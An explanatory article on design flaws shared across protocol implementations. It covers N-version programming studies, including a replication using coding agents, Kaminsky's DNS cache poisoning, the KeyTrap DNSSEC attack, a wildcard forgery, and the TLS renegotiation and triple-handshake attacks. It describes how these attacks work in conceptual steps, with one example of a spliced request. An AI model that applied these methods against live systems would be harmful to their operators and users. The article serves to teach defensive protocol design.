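# Flaws in shared specifications that defeat implementation diversity

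## What do several implementations protect against, and what do they leave exposed?

A protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange messages. Its specification is the document or agreed design that sets out which messages the participants must send, in what order, and what they must do with the replies. Most widely used protocols have several implementations (programs or devices that follow the specification) built by separate teams. Engineers value this implementation diversity because a coding error in one program usually leaves the users of the others unharmed. It helps much less when the fault lies in the design that all the programs follow. In 2008, for example, a weakness in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, affected software from almost every vendor. An implementation can have a specification-level flaw like this one without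 containing a coding error.

Many Internet specifications are published as RFCs (Requests for Comments), a numbered series that includes the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A few capitalised words, defined in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), determine how far an RFC binds an implementer. MUST marks an absolute requirement and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition, so a program that violates either does not conform. SHOULD marks a course that an implementer may depart from for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks a feature that a program can omit and still conform, but programs with and without the feature must be able to work together.

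Security protocols usually begin with a handshake, the opening messages in which two parties agree on keys and settings. Some of these messages must be sent before any shared key protects them, so an attacker on the route can try to tamper with them. A man-in-the-middle can read and change what two parties send each other. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Security Considerations Guidelines*, list this among the active attacks that protocol designers should consider, along with message replay, insertion, deletion and modification. Richardson and Hoyland (2024), in a draft on terminology for the IETF, note that people sometimes use "man-in-the-middle" and "on-path attacker" interchangeably and sometimes for different things. A man-in-the-middle doesn't need a bug, because if the handshake gives the parties no way to notice an altered message, two flawless programs will both accept it.

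### A model with two causes of failure

Suppose that N teams implement one protocol. Over some period each program fails independently with probability p, and the shared design fails with probability q, taking every program with it. All N programs fail if the design fails, or if the design holds and each program happens to fail by itself:

P(all fail) = q + (1 − q)p^N

As a hypothetical example, suppose each of N = 5 programs fails independently with probability p = 0.01, and the shared design fails with probability q = 0.001. The five independent failures coincide with probability 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. Including design failure raises the probability that all five fail to 0.0010000001, or about one in a thousand. Going from one program to two cuts the total from about 0.011 to 0.0011, and a third program cuts it to 0.001001. Further programs make almost no difference because the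 total cannot fall below q. With five programs in place, halving q would reduce the total more than adding any number of new implementations.

Harm can also be measured by the expected proportion of users affected. On a network where each user normally runs one of the five programs, and the programs have equal shares, that proportion is q + (1 − q)p, or about 1.1 per cent, the same as with a single program. With diversity, however, most failures affect only one fifth of the network at a time, and the affected users can switch to a program that still works. A control computer that runs all five programs and takes a majority vote gains more, because the other four outvote a single faulty program, but its risk still cannot fall below q.

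The formula also relies on the programs failing independently when the design is sound. Software engineers began testing that assumption in the 1980s.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

The tests came out of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions on the same input, and a voter accepts the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that a majority fails shrinks rapidly as versions are added. Even in theory, the independence assumption excluded failures caused by the specification. Knight (1986), in *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software*, described the method as relying on versions that fail independently "where specification faults are not the cause".

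Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran the best-known test. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program in Pascal. The program takes simulated radar points, evaluates fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common mistakes. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from a reference program's.

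Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, about 126 inputs would have caused two or more to fail. The observed number was ten times that, about a hundred standard deviations higher. Engineers call the failure of several components from one cause a common-mode failure. Being taught at the same university does not explain the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined, because all of them involved versions from both universities.

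Two of the faults were shared implementation errors, which several programmers made while working from a sound specification. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when the task called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the program had to work with limited precision, so they gave different answers in borderline cases. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle at one of the points can be zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. In Knight and Leveson's opinion, none of the common faults came from an ambiguity or omission in the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

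Programs can fail together even if they contain different mistakes and their teams never spoke to one another or read the same textbook. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently different logical errors in the 27 versions that still caused correlated failures, because certain inputs were difficult for several parts of the solution. Eckhardt and Lee had modelled this effect in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. The probability that two independently chosen versions both fail is the average of θ(x)², which equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all versions fail on each of 2 per cent of inputs and none fail on the rest. The average version then fails on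 1 per cent of inputs, and two versions fail together on 0.5 per cent, fifty times the 0.01 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a founder of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected Knight and Leveson's experiment as a test of the method. They argued that N-version programming requires strict rules for isolation and communication, and that the experiment had measured casual classroom work. They also objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. Their own evidence came from a flight-control program that six teams wrote in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Later testing found five more faults, including one identical pair.

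Knight and Leveson responded around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that independence concerns failures on the same input, which a count of identical faults does not measure. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for the flight-control study, so nobody could tell whether its versions failed independently. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which Knight and Leveson thought left the six versions with practically the same design. A NASA-led study of twenty versions, in which Kelly took part and which used a development method close to UCLA's, had also rejected the hypothesis of independence.

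The reply is convincing on whether separately written versions fail independently, since both studies in its comparison that tested independence rejected it. The critics had a stronger objection about scale. An experiment with one small program written by students cannot show how strongly failures will be correlated in a large system written by professionals, and Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their result was conditional on the application.

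The extra versions still improved reliability, even though their failures were correlated. In Knight and Leveson's figures, the average single version failed on 0.0007 of the inputs and the average group of three on 0.00004, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. Had the same programs failed independently, their individual failure counts imply a rate near 0.000001 for groups of three, an improvement of more than 600 times. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit. American aviation practice allows no more than one failure of a critical system in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at such levels.

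Cost kept the technique mostly within safety-critical engineering for decades. Language models have now made additional versions cheap, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used such models to repeat the 1986 experiment with the original specification. Combining five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages did not reliably prevent programs from failing together. Among the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

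Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times in the million tests, while the average group of three failed 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Counting the combinations shows that 10,296 of those 11,844 groups contained at least two of the 27 programs that had no failures, which guaranteed a correct majority. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, so voting removed the failures that occurred in only one program of a group and left those shared by a majority.

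Ron and colleagues' fault analysis traces only one group of failures to a real ambiguity in the specification, although their introduction says that most of the errors trace back to weaknesses in it. The text left open whether a program should compare the interior angle at a point or the complementary angle, and under the prescribed rounding rule the two choices gave different answers in very close cases. The most common mistake arose in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although the smallest circle that contains them can be smaller. Nothing in the specification called for that shortcut. The programs may have had the same mistakes because of shared training data, which would be a form of error correlation between AI models.

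### Correct programs that disagree

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson also identified the consistent comparison problem, which can arise even when no program is faulty. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of Pullum's textbook on software fault tolerance, works through their example. Three programs read a sensor, calculate an intermediate value and compare it with a threshold to choose what to do next. They calculate the value in different ways, so their results differ slightly. With a threshold of 100, two programs might get 99.9999 and the third 100.0001, so the third takes a different path. If the other two then reach a second threshold and fall on either side of it, the voter receives three quite different outputs and finds no majority among them, even though each may be acceptable for the application.

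Rounding before the comparison only moves the point at which programs can disagree, because two nearly equal values can still fall on either side of a rounding boundary. A rule that always gave neighbouring values the same result would have to give 1 and 2 the same result, then 2 and 3, and so on until every number had the same result. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson used this argument to prove that no rule each program applies on its own can guarantee agreement, apart from a useless rule that maps every value to the same constant. The programs can exchange their intermediate values before comparing them, but this makes them less independent. They can also signal that a comparison was too close to trust, so that the voter temporarily ignores their output.

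The damage depends on what state the system keeps. If it calculates each output afresh, the disagreement ends as soon as the sensor reading moves away from the threshold. If one program has permanently marked a sensor as broken while another still relies on it, the two may never agree again. The textbook attributes the disagreement to the specification, which would have to fix every intermediate result to the last bit to prevent it, and probably cannot. Adding versions does not solve the problem, because a single program would have taken one of the acceptable paths with no other version to disagree with it.

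### Telling the flaws apart

An imaginary protocol for networked door locks can illustrate the three kinds of specification flaw. If the specification says that a lock MUST open for any message containing its serial number, the flaw is required, and every conforming lock opens for anyone who has read the number off the case. If it says that a lock MAY also ask for a password, the flaw is permitted, since a lock without a password conforms but a careful maker can still require one. If it limits passwords to eight characters without saying how to handle longer ones, the flaw is an ambiguity. One maker might reject a longer password while another silently cuts it short, so that its lock opens for passwords the owner believes are wrong.

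A shared implementation error can look like a specification flaw from outside, with many products failing on the same day, but the unsafe programs violate the specification. If the specification says that a lock MUST check the password and four makers all implement the check incorrectly, the specification is sound and each maker can fix its own product.

In most cases, whether several implementations can protect against a flaw depends on whether an implementer could avoid it and still conform to the specification and interoperate with other products. Interoperability matters because a specification may permit a safer choice that other products don't support. For example, our lock maker may require a password and still conform, but if most phone apps cannot send one, those apps cannot open the lock.

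| Kind of flaw | Does the unsafe program conform? | Could one implementer avoid the flaw and still conform and interoperate? | What a repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Yes | No | A new specification, then new programs |
| Permitted | Yes | Yes, unless others depend on the unsafe option | A safer choice in each program, preferably a stricter text |
| Ambiguous | Yes, on one reading | Sometimes; not if the harm comes from two readings meeting | A clearer text and programs that agree on it |
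| Shared implementation error | No | Yes | A correction in each faulty program |

In the model above, a flaw that the specification requires counts towards q, which adding implementations does not reduce. An implementation error shared by several teams does not change q, but it makes p^N underestimate the risk. Diversity helps against flaws that the specification permits but does not require, to the extent that some teams choose the safe option. If every team chooses the same unsafe option because it is convenient, users are as exposed as if the specification had required it.

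Two further categories don't fit this question well. Competing makers can share a design habit that no document requires, so there is no text to check conformance against. A protocol can also reward participants for breaking its rules, so an implementer can easily follow them but loses money by doing so.

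## How did one weakness in DNS affect almost every vendor?

In 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher at IOActive, found a fast way to make DNS software store false addresses. His method worked because the DNS specification identified each query with only a 16-bit number, and most implementers had added nothing else for an attacker to guess.

### Lookups and the cache

When a user opens www.example.com, a program on the user's device called the stub resolver sends the name to a recursive resolver, usually run by an Internet provider or employer. If the recursive resolver has no stored answer, it queries the authoritative servers, which hold the official records. A root server refers it to the .com servers, one of those refers it to the example.com servers, and one of those returns the address. The recursive resolver sends the address to the stub resolver and keeps a copy in its cache until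 the record's time to live runs out.

Queries and replies normally travel over UDP, a transport protocol that sends single messages without first setting up a connection. On many networks a sender can put a false source address on such a message, so the resolver needs some way to recognise a genuine reply. Each query carries a 16-bit transaction ID, which the server copies into its reply. The reply must also arrive at the port the query was sent from. A port is a number that tells a computer which program a message is for. An attacker who cannot see the query has to guess whatever is unpredictable in it. In a cache poisoning attack, a forged reply matches the query and arrives before the genuine one, so the resolver caches the false record and gives it to all its users.

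Before 2008, caching made poisoning slow. *Recursive DNS Architectures and Vulnerability Implications*, by Dagon, Antonakakis and colleagues, puts the usual gap between a query and its genuine reply at about 100 milliseconds. An attacker whose forged reply missed that window had to wait for the genuine record to expire, typically days later, before the resolver would look up the name again.

### Kaminsky's method

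Kaminsky avoided the wait by using names that do not exist. The attacker makes the resolver look up a random name such as x7q2.example.com, which cannot be in the cache, and sends a burst of forged replies with different IDs. If the genuine reply ("no such name") arrives first, the attacker immediately tries another random name.

A false address for x7q2.example.com would be useless by itself, so the forged reply also contains an authority record, which names the servers responsible for a domain. Resolvers already ignored extra records about unrelated domains, so a reply to a query about example.com could not change the records for google.com. But a record naming the attacker's machine as the server for example.com passes this check, because the random name belongs to example.com. After the attacker makes one correct guess, the resolver sends its later queries about example.com to the attacker,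 who can redirect the domain's web traffic and intercept its email.

If the attacker sends F different guesses per attempt and there are S possible combinations, one attempt succeeds with probability F/S, and at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − F/S)^n. The table assumes 100 forged replies per attempt. Its last row adds a source port chosen at random from 16,384 (2^14), which raises the number of combinations from 2^16 to 2^30.

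| What the attacker must guess | Pace of attempts | Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID only | One a day, as the cache expires | 1 in 655 | 454 | About 15 months |
| ID only | Ten a second, with random names | 1 in 655 | 454 | 45 seconds |
| ID and port | Ten a second, with random names | 1 in 10.7 million | 7.4 million | 8.6 days |

Random ports multiply the attacker's work by 16,384, but the attack can still succeed. The attacker in the last row sends a thousand forged replies a second for more than a week, which an operator has a fair chance of noticing. With ten times the bandwidth, the same attack would take less than a day.

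### The coordinated repair

A patch for one resolver would have given attackers a hint about how to attack all the others, so the vendors had to act together. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) dates the first contact by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps vendors handle security flaws, to 19 March. On 31 March, 16 researchers met at Microsoft and agreed to release patches for all platforms at the same time, according to *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole* (Prince, 2008). CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors. It first asked who had written their own DNS software, without giving details, and then sent a second message explaining the flaw and the schedule.

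The vendors announced the flaw and released their patches on 8 July. The patches made resolvers send each query from a random port, an idea that CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) credits to the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein. Kaminsky intended to keep the details secret until the Black Hat security conference on 7 August, to give operators a month to install the patches.

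Many people objected to the secrecy. Some said the attack was old, some said Kaminsky should have described it immediately, and others asked why nobody had included them. Paul Vixie, who had founded the maker of the widely used resolver BIND and was coordinating the vendors' response, answered them that July in CircleID's *Not a Guessing Game*. He replied to those who wanted the details at once, "Do you mind if we patch the important parts of the infrastructure first?" He also warned people who were guessing at the method in public that they would control the schedule if they guessed correctly.

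That happened on 21 July, when the details leaked 17 days early. Attack code appeared two days later in Metasploit, a popular toolkit for testing attacks, and compromises of sites had been confirmed by 30 July. Faber concluded that the long private phase had added very little risk, but that the leak had led to attacks before operators finished patching. The dates support Vixie on the need for delay. The complaint about who was included is stronger, because CERT/CC recorded first notifying dnsmasq, which needed a fix, on 9 July, a day after the public release.

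Faber also checked whether queries left from changing ports, which showed how quickly the patches spread. Among home users, 70 per cent of machines were vulnerable at the start and 47 per cent after the first weekend. Little changed in the second week, and patching was complete after about a month. Among servers, 62 per cent were vulnerable at the start. That share fell more steadily, but about a quarter were still vulnerable when patching levelled off a month later.

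Some operators gained little from installing the patch. Many routers and firewalls perform network address translation, which lets several machines share one Internet address, and this often replaced the random port with a predictable one. Faber estimated that the problem affected 5 to 10 per cent. Vixie advised operators to move their resolvers outside such devices. *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), an advisory from BIND's maker, the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), warned that the patch could also noticeably slow servers handling 10,000 or more queries a second.

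### Was everybody vulnerable?

At the press briefing on 8 July, Kaminsky said the flaw affected "not just Microsoft, not just ISC BIND, not just Cisco, but everybody". He explained that a design bug appears in many vendors' products because each system is behaving as it should.

CERT/CC's list of 91 vendors marks 37 as affected, 10 as not affected and 44 as unknown. Some of the ten had no relevant product, but at least five had resolvers that already randomised their ports: Bernstein's djbdns, PowerDNS, Unbound, MaraDNS and the public service OpenDNS. PowerDNS had done so since April 2006, and it also dropped a query if near misses suggested someone was guessing.

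At least a dozen of the 37 affected vendors, including IBM, Sun, Red Hat and F5, were distributing BIND or applying its maker's patches. Part of what looked like a universal design flaw was therefore many vendors relying on the same program, and more implementation diversity would have helped with that part.

In the classification above, Kaminsky's flaw was one that the specification permitted but did not require. The specification fixed the ID at 16 bits but left the choice of source port to the resolver. An authoritative server replies to whichever port the query came from, so a resolver could randomise its ports without any change to the servers. Diversity protected users of the resolvers that did this. Most users lacked this protection because most implementers had made the same convenient choice to pick one port at startup and keep it.

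Even NLnet Labs, a careful implementer and the maker of Unbound, told CERT/CC that the protocol was still inherently vulnerable to forgery and that DNSSEC was the only real solution.

### DNSSEC and KeyTrap

DNSSEC (DNS Security Extensions) protects DNS records with digital signatures. The owner of a domain signs its records and publishes the public key. The parent domain publishes a signed fingerprint of that key, so a resolver can check a chain of signatures from the root of the DNS down to the record. An attacker who guesses the ID and the port still cannot produce a valid signature. DNSSEC works only if owners sign their domains and resolvers check the signatures. In a comment on Vixie's article in July 2008, David Conrad counted four signed top-level domains and almost no resolvers that checked signatures. Nobody had yet signed the root. The vendors chose random ports because they could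 deploy them that summer.

The remedy, DNSSEC, also had a specification flaw, which Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024) named KeyTrap in *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*. DNSSEC's designers worried that strict checking would make domains unreachable whenever a key was out of date or misconfigured, so they specified that resolvers should keep trying after a check fails. A signature identifies its key partly by a key tag, a 16-bit number that the resolver calculates by adding up the key's data. Different keys can have the same tag. Under RFC 4035, a resolver MUST try every matching key until one verifies the signature or none are left, and under RFC 6840, it SHOULD try every signature on a record before rejecting the record.

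An attacker can exploit both rules with their own domain. They generate k keys that share a tag, attach s invalid signatures to a record, and get the victim's resolver to look the record up. The resolver then performs k × s checks, all of which fail. Heftrig and colleagues used 582 keys and 340 signatures, so a single reply caused 197,880 checks. On Unbound, that lookup took about two million times as many processor instructions as an ordinary one.

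Every validating resolver tested was vulnerable, but some stalled for much longer than others. A single request stopped Knot Resolver for 51 seconds, PowerDNS for about three minutes, Unbound for 17 minutes and BIND for more than 16 hours. BIND stalled longest because it searched the whole list of keys again each time it needed the next one. Unbound repeated the failed query five times. Knot stalled for the shortest time because its buffer held only 126 keys, a limit its developers regarded as a bug and later removed.

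RFC 6840 only recommends trying every signature, so a cautious implementer could have stopped after one and still conformed. That would have prevented the most efficient form of the attack but not removed the flaw. When Heftrig and colleagues combined a single signature with 582 keys, ten requests a second were enough to make Unbound lose more than 99 per cent of its legitimate queries. The rule about keys allowed no safer choice. It had been in the standards since 1999 and in BIND's code since August 2000. Some experts had worried about colliding key tags, but as with predictable ports before 2008, vendors acted only after someone demonstrated a practical attack.

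The repair began on 2 November 2023, when the researchers disclosed the flaw to a closed group that grew to 31 vendors, operators and standards experts. Several early patches failed:

- Akamai first allowed 32 failed checks per query. The researchers spread the work over many queries and stalled the server with 150 requests a second.
- BIND's developers allowed no failures at all. The researchers switched to a variant that makes the resolver compare key fingerprints instead of signatures, and the patched server lost more than 72 per cent of legitimate queries.
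- Akamai then also limited the number of keys with the same tag to four. The researchers answered with a reply containing 313 different sets of records, each with a valid signature, so that the limit on failures never applied.

Akamai produced the first patch to withstand every variant. It allowed at most four keys with the same tag and 16 failed checks, and it limited the type of query used in the last attack to eight checks in total.

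The vendors had to violate the standard to protect their users. A resolver with these limits may reject a correctly signed record that the standard requires it to accept, for instance if five of a domain's keys share a tag. This seems to matter little in practice, because Heftrig and colleagues found only two domains with colliding keys among the million most popular, and neither had more than two such keys. The patches also fix the weakness only partly. One attack request to a patched Unbound still used as much processing as eight ordinary requests, and the researchers think that preventing the attacks completely would require revising DNSSEC.

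### Ports and signatures in 2025 and 2026

Random ports are still the main protection for lookups without DNSSEC, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to recover the port. In *Cross Layer Attacks and How to Use Them* (2020), Amit Klein worked out the state of an operating system's random number generator from other network traffic and used it to predict the port. Vendors have since fixed that weakness. *XDRI Attacks* (2022) describes two models of Tenda home router that chose one port at startup and never changed it. The routers derived the port from a clock that had just reset to 1 January 1970, so attackers could predict even the first choice.

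BIND had a similar fault until October 2025. According to ISC's *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025), a weak random number generator could let an attacker predict both the port and the ID. This was an implementation error, so other resolvers did not necessarily share it. Another BIND update, in September 2026, fixed 14 vulnerabilities, some of which could lead to cache poisoning (Arghire, *ISC Patches 14 Vulnerabilities in BIND 9 Security Update*, 2026).

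*Cross User/App Network Attacks* (Shahar and Klein, 2026) describes a newer attack that worked on Windows, Android and systemd-resolved, a common stub resolver for Linux. A malicious app on the victim's device, which needs no special permissions, discovers which port the stub resolver is using and passes it to an accomplice elsewhere on the Internet. The accomplice then has only the 16-bit ID left to guess, as in 2008. The attack also requires a router that leaves port numbers unchanged and a network that lets forged source addresses through. Measurements cited in the paper suggest that about 30 per cent of the separately run networks that make up the Internet still let such addresses through. Several vendors have released patches.

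DNSSEC would defeat such forgeries, but the stub resolvers in this study do not check signatures by default. Recursive resolvers check them more often. Heftrig and colleagues cite a measurement from December 2023 in which 31 per cent of web users worldwide relied on a validating resolver. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang, Bertino and colleagues, 2025), updated in 2026, scanned 143,186 open resolvers that May and found that 62,618, or 44 per cent, validated. The first figure counts users and the second counts resolvers, so they don't establish a trend. Signing has spread much further among top-level domains. In September 2026, at least 1,309 of 1,438 returned signed proofs that a name does not exist, whereas only four were signed in 2008. A domain below them gains protection only if its owner signs it too.

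Zhang and colleagues also found a gap between the DNSSEC standards. A wildcard record such as *.example.com supplies an answer for names that have no record of their own. Its signature includes a count of the parts of the name after the asterisk. The standards set a maximum for this count but no minimum that would keep the wildcard inside the signer's domain. The owner of attacker.test can therefore sign a record with a count of one, which a resolver reconstructs as *.test, a name that belongs to the parent domain. If the resolver reuses cached wildcards to answer later queries, as another standard allows, it can return the attacker's address for a neighbouring name such as nope.test and mark the answer as authenticated.

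The tested versions of BIND, Unbound, Knot Resolver and PowerDNS all accepted the malformed wildcard, but Unbound blocked the basic forgery because it rechecked the signature before using the wildcard for another name. Two other resolvers, Technitium and Hickory, were not affected by this forgery because they did not reuse wildcards in this way. The attack needs a particular kind of signed record from the parent domain, which 51 top-level domains supplied, and it cannot replace arbitrary existing records. The makers of the four resolvers that accepted the wildcard have all released fixes, and Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing minimum to the standard.

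## Why did TLS fail when both ends followed the standard, and did formal proofs help?

The wildcard flaw in DNSSEC came from a check that the standards left out. Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts most web traffic and much email, had similar gaps. In 2009 and 2014, researchers showed how an attacker could splice handshakes so that a server attributed the attacker's messages to another user, although the user's software and the server both followed the standard. The 2014 attack worked even when both ends had installed the fix for the 2009 attack. Cryptographers had already published proofs that TLS was secure, but the proofs left out features that the attacks used, so the attacks did not contradict them.

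### What a TLS handshake establishes

TLS 1.2, the newest version until 2018, allows several forms of handshake. The simplest uses RSA, a method in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it:

1. The browser sends a ClientHello, which contains a random number and a list of the algorithms it supports.
2. The server replies with a ServerHello, which contains its own random number, its choice of algorithms and a session identifier. It also sends a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches that a public key belongs to, say, bank.example.
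3. The browser picks a secret value, the pre-master secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it.
4. Both ends mix the pre-master secret with the two random numbers to get the master secret, from which they derive the encryption keys.
5. Each end sends a Finished message. It contains a checksum of the handshake messages so far, calculated with the master secret.

The Finished messages expose tampering. If a man-in-the-middle changes the list of algorithms, for example, the browser and the server have different records of the handshake and their checksums don't match. (Downgrade attacks succeed where this protection is missing or too weak.)

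After the handshake, the browser shares keys with the holder of the bank's certificate, and both ends agree on the settings. The bank does not yet know who the user is. It could have asked for a client certificate during the handshake, but most websites identify users afterwards with a cookie, a short secret that the browser attaches to every request.

### The attacker's words at the front of the victim's request

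TLS 1.2 and earlier versions also allow renegotiation, in which either end starts a new handshake over a connection that is already encrypted. Web servers mainly used it to ask for a client certificate when a user opened a protected directory, since by then the connection already existed. In November 2009, Ray and Dispensa (2009), in *Renegotiating TLS*, showed that an attacker could pass off a victim's first handshake as a renegotiation of the attacker's own connection:

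1. The victim's browser tries to connect to the server. The attacker intercepts its ClientHello and holds it back.
2. The attacker opens an ordinary TLS connection to the same server.
3. Over that connection, the attacker sends the beginning of a web request and stops in the middle of a line.
4. The attacker now passes on the browser's ClientHello, encrypted inside the same connection. The server treats it as a request to renegotiate.
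5. The attacker relays the rest of the handshake unchanged. The browser receives the server's genuine certificate and shows no warning.
6. The browser sends its request, encrypted with new keys that the attacker doesn't have. The server joins it to the attacker's unfinished line.

With a hypothetical bank, the server might end up with this request:

```
GET /transfer?to=attacker HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore: GET /balance HTTP/1.1
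Host: bank.example
Cookie: session=4f7a
```

The attacker wrote the first line and the words "X-Ignore: ", and the browser wrote everything else. Web servers skip header lines that they don't recognise, so the server ignores the victim's real request for the balance, which is now part of the made-up X-Ignore header. The victim's cookie then authorises the attacker's transfer. The attacker never reads the cookie or the bank's reply.

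Ray and Dispensa demonstrated the attack on recent versions of Apache and Microsoft IIS, two of the main web servers. Client certificates gave no protection, because HTTP, the protocol for web requests, had no way for a server to ask a browser to resend its request after presenting a certificate. Servers instead applied the certificate retroactively to whatever had already arrived. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension* (Rescorla, Ray and colleagues, 2010) also describes an attack outside the web, on email, in which the attacker first sends a command that stores text where the attacker can see it. The server then stores the victim's login, including the password, as that text.

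TLS did not ensure continuity between handshakes. Each handshake proved that its two participants agreed about that handshake, but nothing proved that the server had the same partner in both handshakes. In the classification used for DNS above, the specification permitted this flaw without requiring it, because a server could refuse to renegotiate and still conform. Users of servers that refused were safe from it. Browser makers could do much less, because the browser saw only a single, ordinary handshake.

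Eric Rescorla, a long-standing editor of the TLS standards, told the IETF's TLS working group about the attack in *TLS renegotiation issue* and proposed what he called "the obvious fix". The IETF published it in February 2010 as RFC 5746. Under the fix, both ends save the checksums (12 bytes each in TLS) from their last Finished messages. When a client renegotiates, it puts its saved checksum into the new ClientHello, and the server replies with both checksums. In a first handshake, the field for these checksums is empty.

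With this repair, step 4 fails. The browser is starting its first handshake, so it sends an empty field, while the server expects the checksum from the attacker's handshake and aborts. The attacker cannot insert the right value, because the browser and the server would then have different records of the handshake and their Finished messages would not match.

The transition was awkward because the repair needed changes at both ends. A browser connecting to an old server could not tell whether the server was vulnerable or merely refused all renegotiation, so it had to either break off many harmless connections or accept some dangerous ones. Some old servers also violated the existing standards by rejecting any ClientHello with an unfamiliar field. Rescorla and colleagues therefore let browsers signal support for the repair through a dummy entry in the list of algorithms, because old servers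 reliably ignored such entries.

### Three handshakes defeat the repair

The 2014 attack combined renegotiation with session resumption, which lets a client and a server that have connected before save time by reusing their stored master secret. They exchange new random numbers and Finished messages but skip the certificate and the pre-master secret.

Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*, describe how a malicious website can use this to impersonate a visitor at another server, the target. The visitor must have a client certificate and be willing to present it to both. The attack takes three handshakes:

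1. **Full handshake.** The victim's browser connects to the attacker's site, and the attacker connects to the target. The attacker copies the random numbers and the session identifier from one connection to the other but sends the browser its own certificate in place of the target's. The browser encrypts the pre-master secret for the attacker, who decrypts it and encrypts it again for the target. Both connections now have the same master secret. Their Finished messages still differ, because one record contains the attacker's certificate and the other the target's.
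2. **Resumption.** The browser reconnects to the attacker's site and resumes the session. The attacker forwards every message to the target unchanged. No certificate appears this time, so the two records are identical, and so are the Finished messages. The attacker still knows the keys and uses them to send the target a request for something that only the victim may do.
3. **Renegotiation.** The target starts a new handshake to ask for a client certificate. The attacker forwards this too. The browser's ClientHello contains the checksum from the second handshake, which is exactly what the target expects, so the check added by RFC 5746 passes. The victim's certificate then authorises the request that the attacker sent earlier.

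The attacker doesn't have the keys from the third handshake but no longer needs them. RFC 5746 tied each handshake to the previous one on the same connection. But resumption started a new connection, and nothing tied it to the handshake in which the browser saw the attacker's certificate.

Avoiding RSA did not necessarily help, because the attacker could also synchronise the keys under Diffie–Hellman. In this method, each end combines its own secret number with a public value from the other. The server chooses a large prime p, a base g and a secret number s, and sends P = g^s mod p (the remainder after dividing g^s by p). The client picks a secret number c, sends g^c mod p and calculates P^c mod p. The server gets the same result by calculating (g^c)^s mod p from the client's value.

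The attacker passes P to the browser but replaces the prime with P(P − 1), which is not prime. Every power of P leaves the remainder P when divided by this number, so the browser gets P whatever secret it picks. If P is 7, for example, the attacker sends 42, and dividing 7² = 49 or 7³ = 343 by 42 leaves 7. The attacker then sends g to the target as the client's value, so the target calculates g^s mod p, which is also P.

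A browser could have defeated this variant by checking that the number was prime. No mainstream TLS program made a full check, because developers considered it too slow. As with the fixed ports in DNS, the specification left the choice open, and separate teams made the same convenient choice.

Most of the client programs that Bhargavan and colleagues tested also let the server certificate change during renegotiation without telling the user, and the attack depends on this. Browser makers could therefore protect users by refusing such changes, and some did before any new standard appeared. The attack threatened far fewer people than the one from 2009. The Register (2014) quoted Adam Langley, a Google engineer, advising people not to panic because most had never used a client certificate.

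Some login protocols were also vulnerable because they used the Finished message as a unique name for a TLS connection. Including that name in a login was supposed to stop anyone from relaying the login to another server. After the second handshake, the victim's connection and the attacker's connection had the same name, so a relayed login succeeded.

Langley described the cause on his blog, ImperialViolet (2014). The handshake, he wrote, "hashes in too little information, and always has". In the old formula, PRF is a function that mixes its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can predict the output without the secret:

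master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "master secret", client random + server random)

An attacker who copied the random numbers and relayed the pre-master secret got the same result on two connections. The missing property was that different sessions should have different master secrets. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*, published as RFC 7627, changed the formula:

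master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "extended master secret", session hash)

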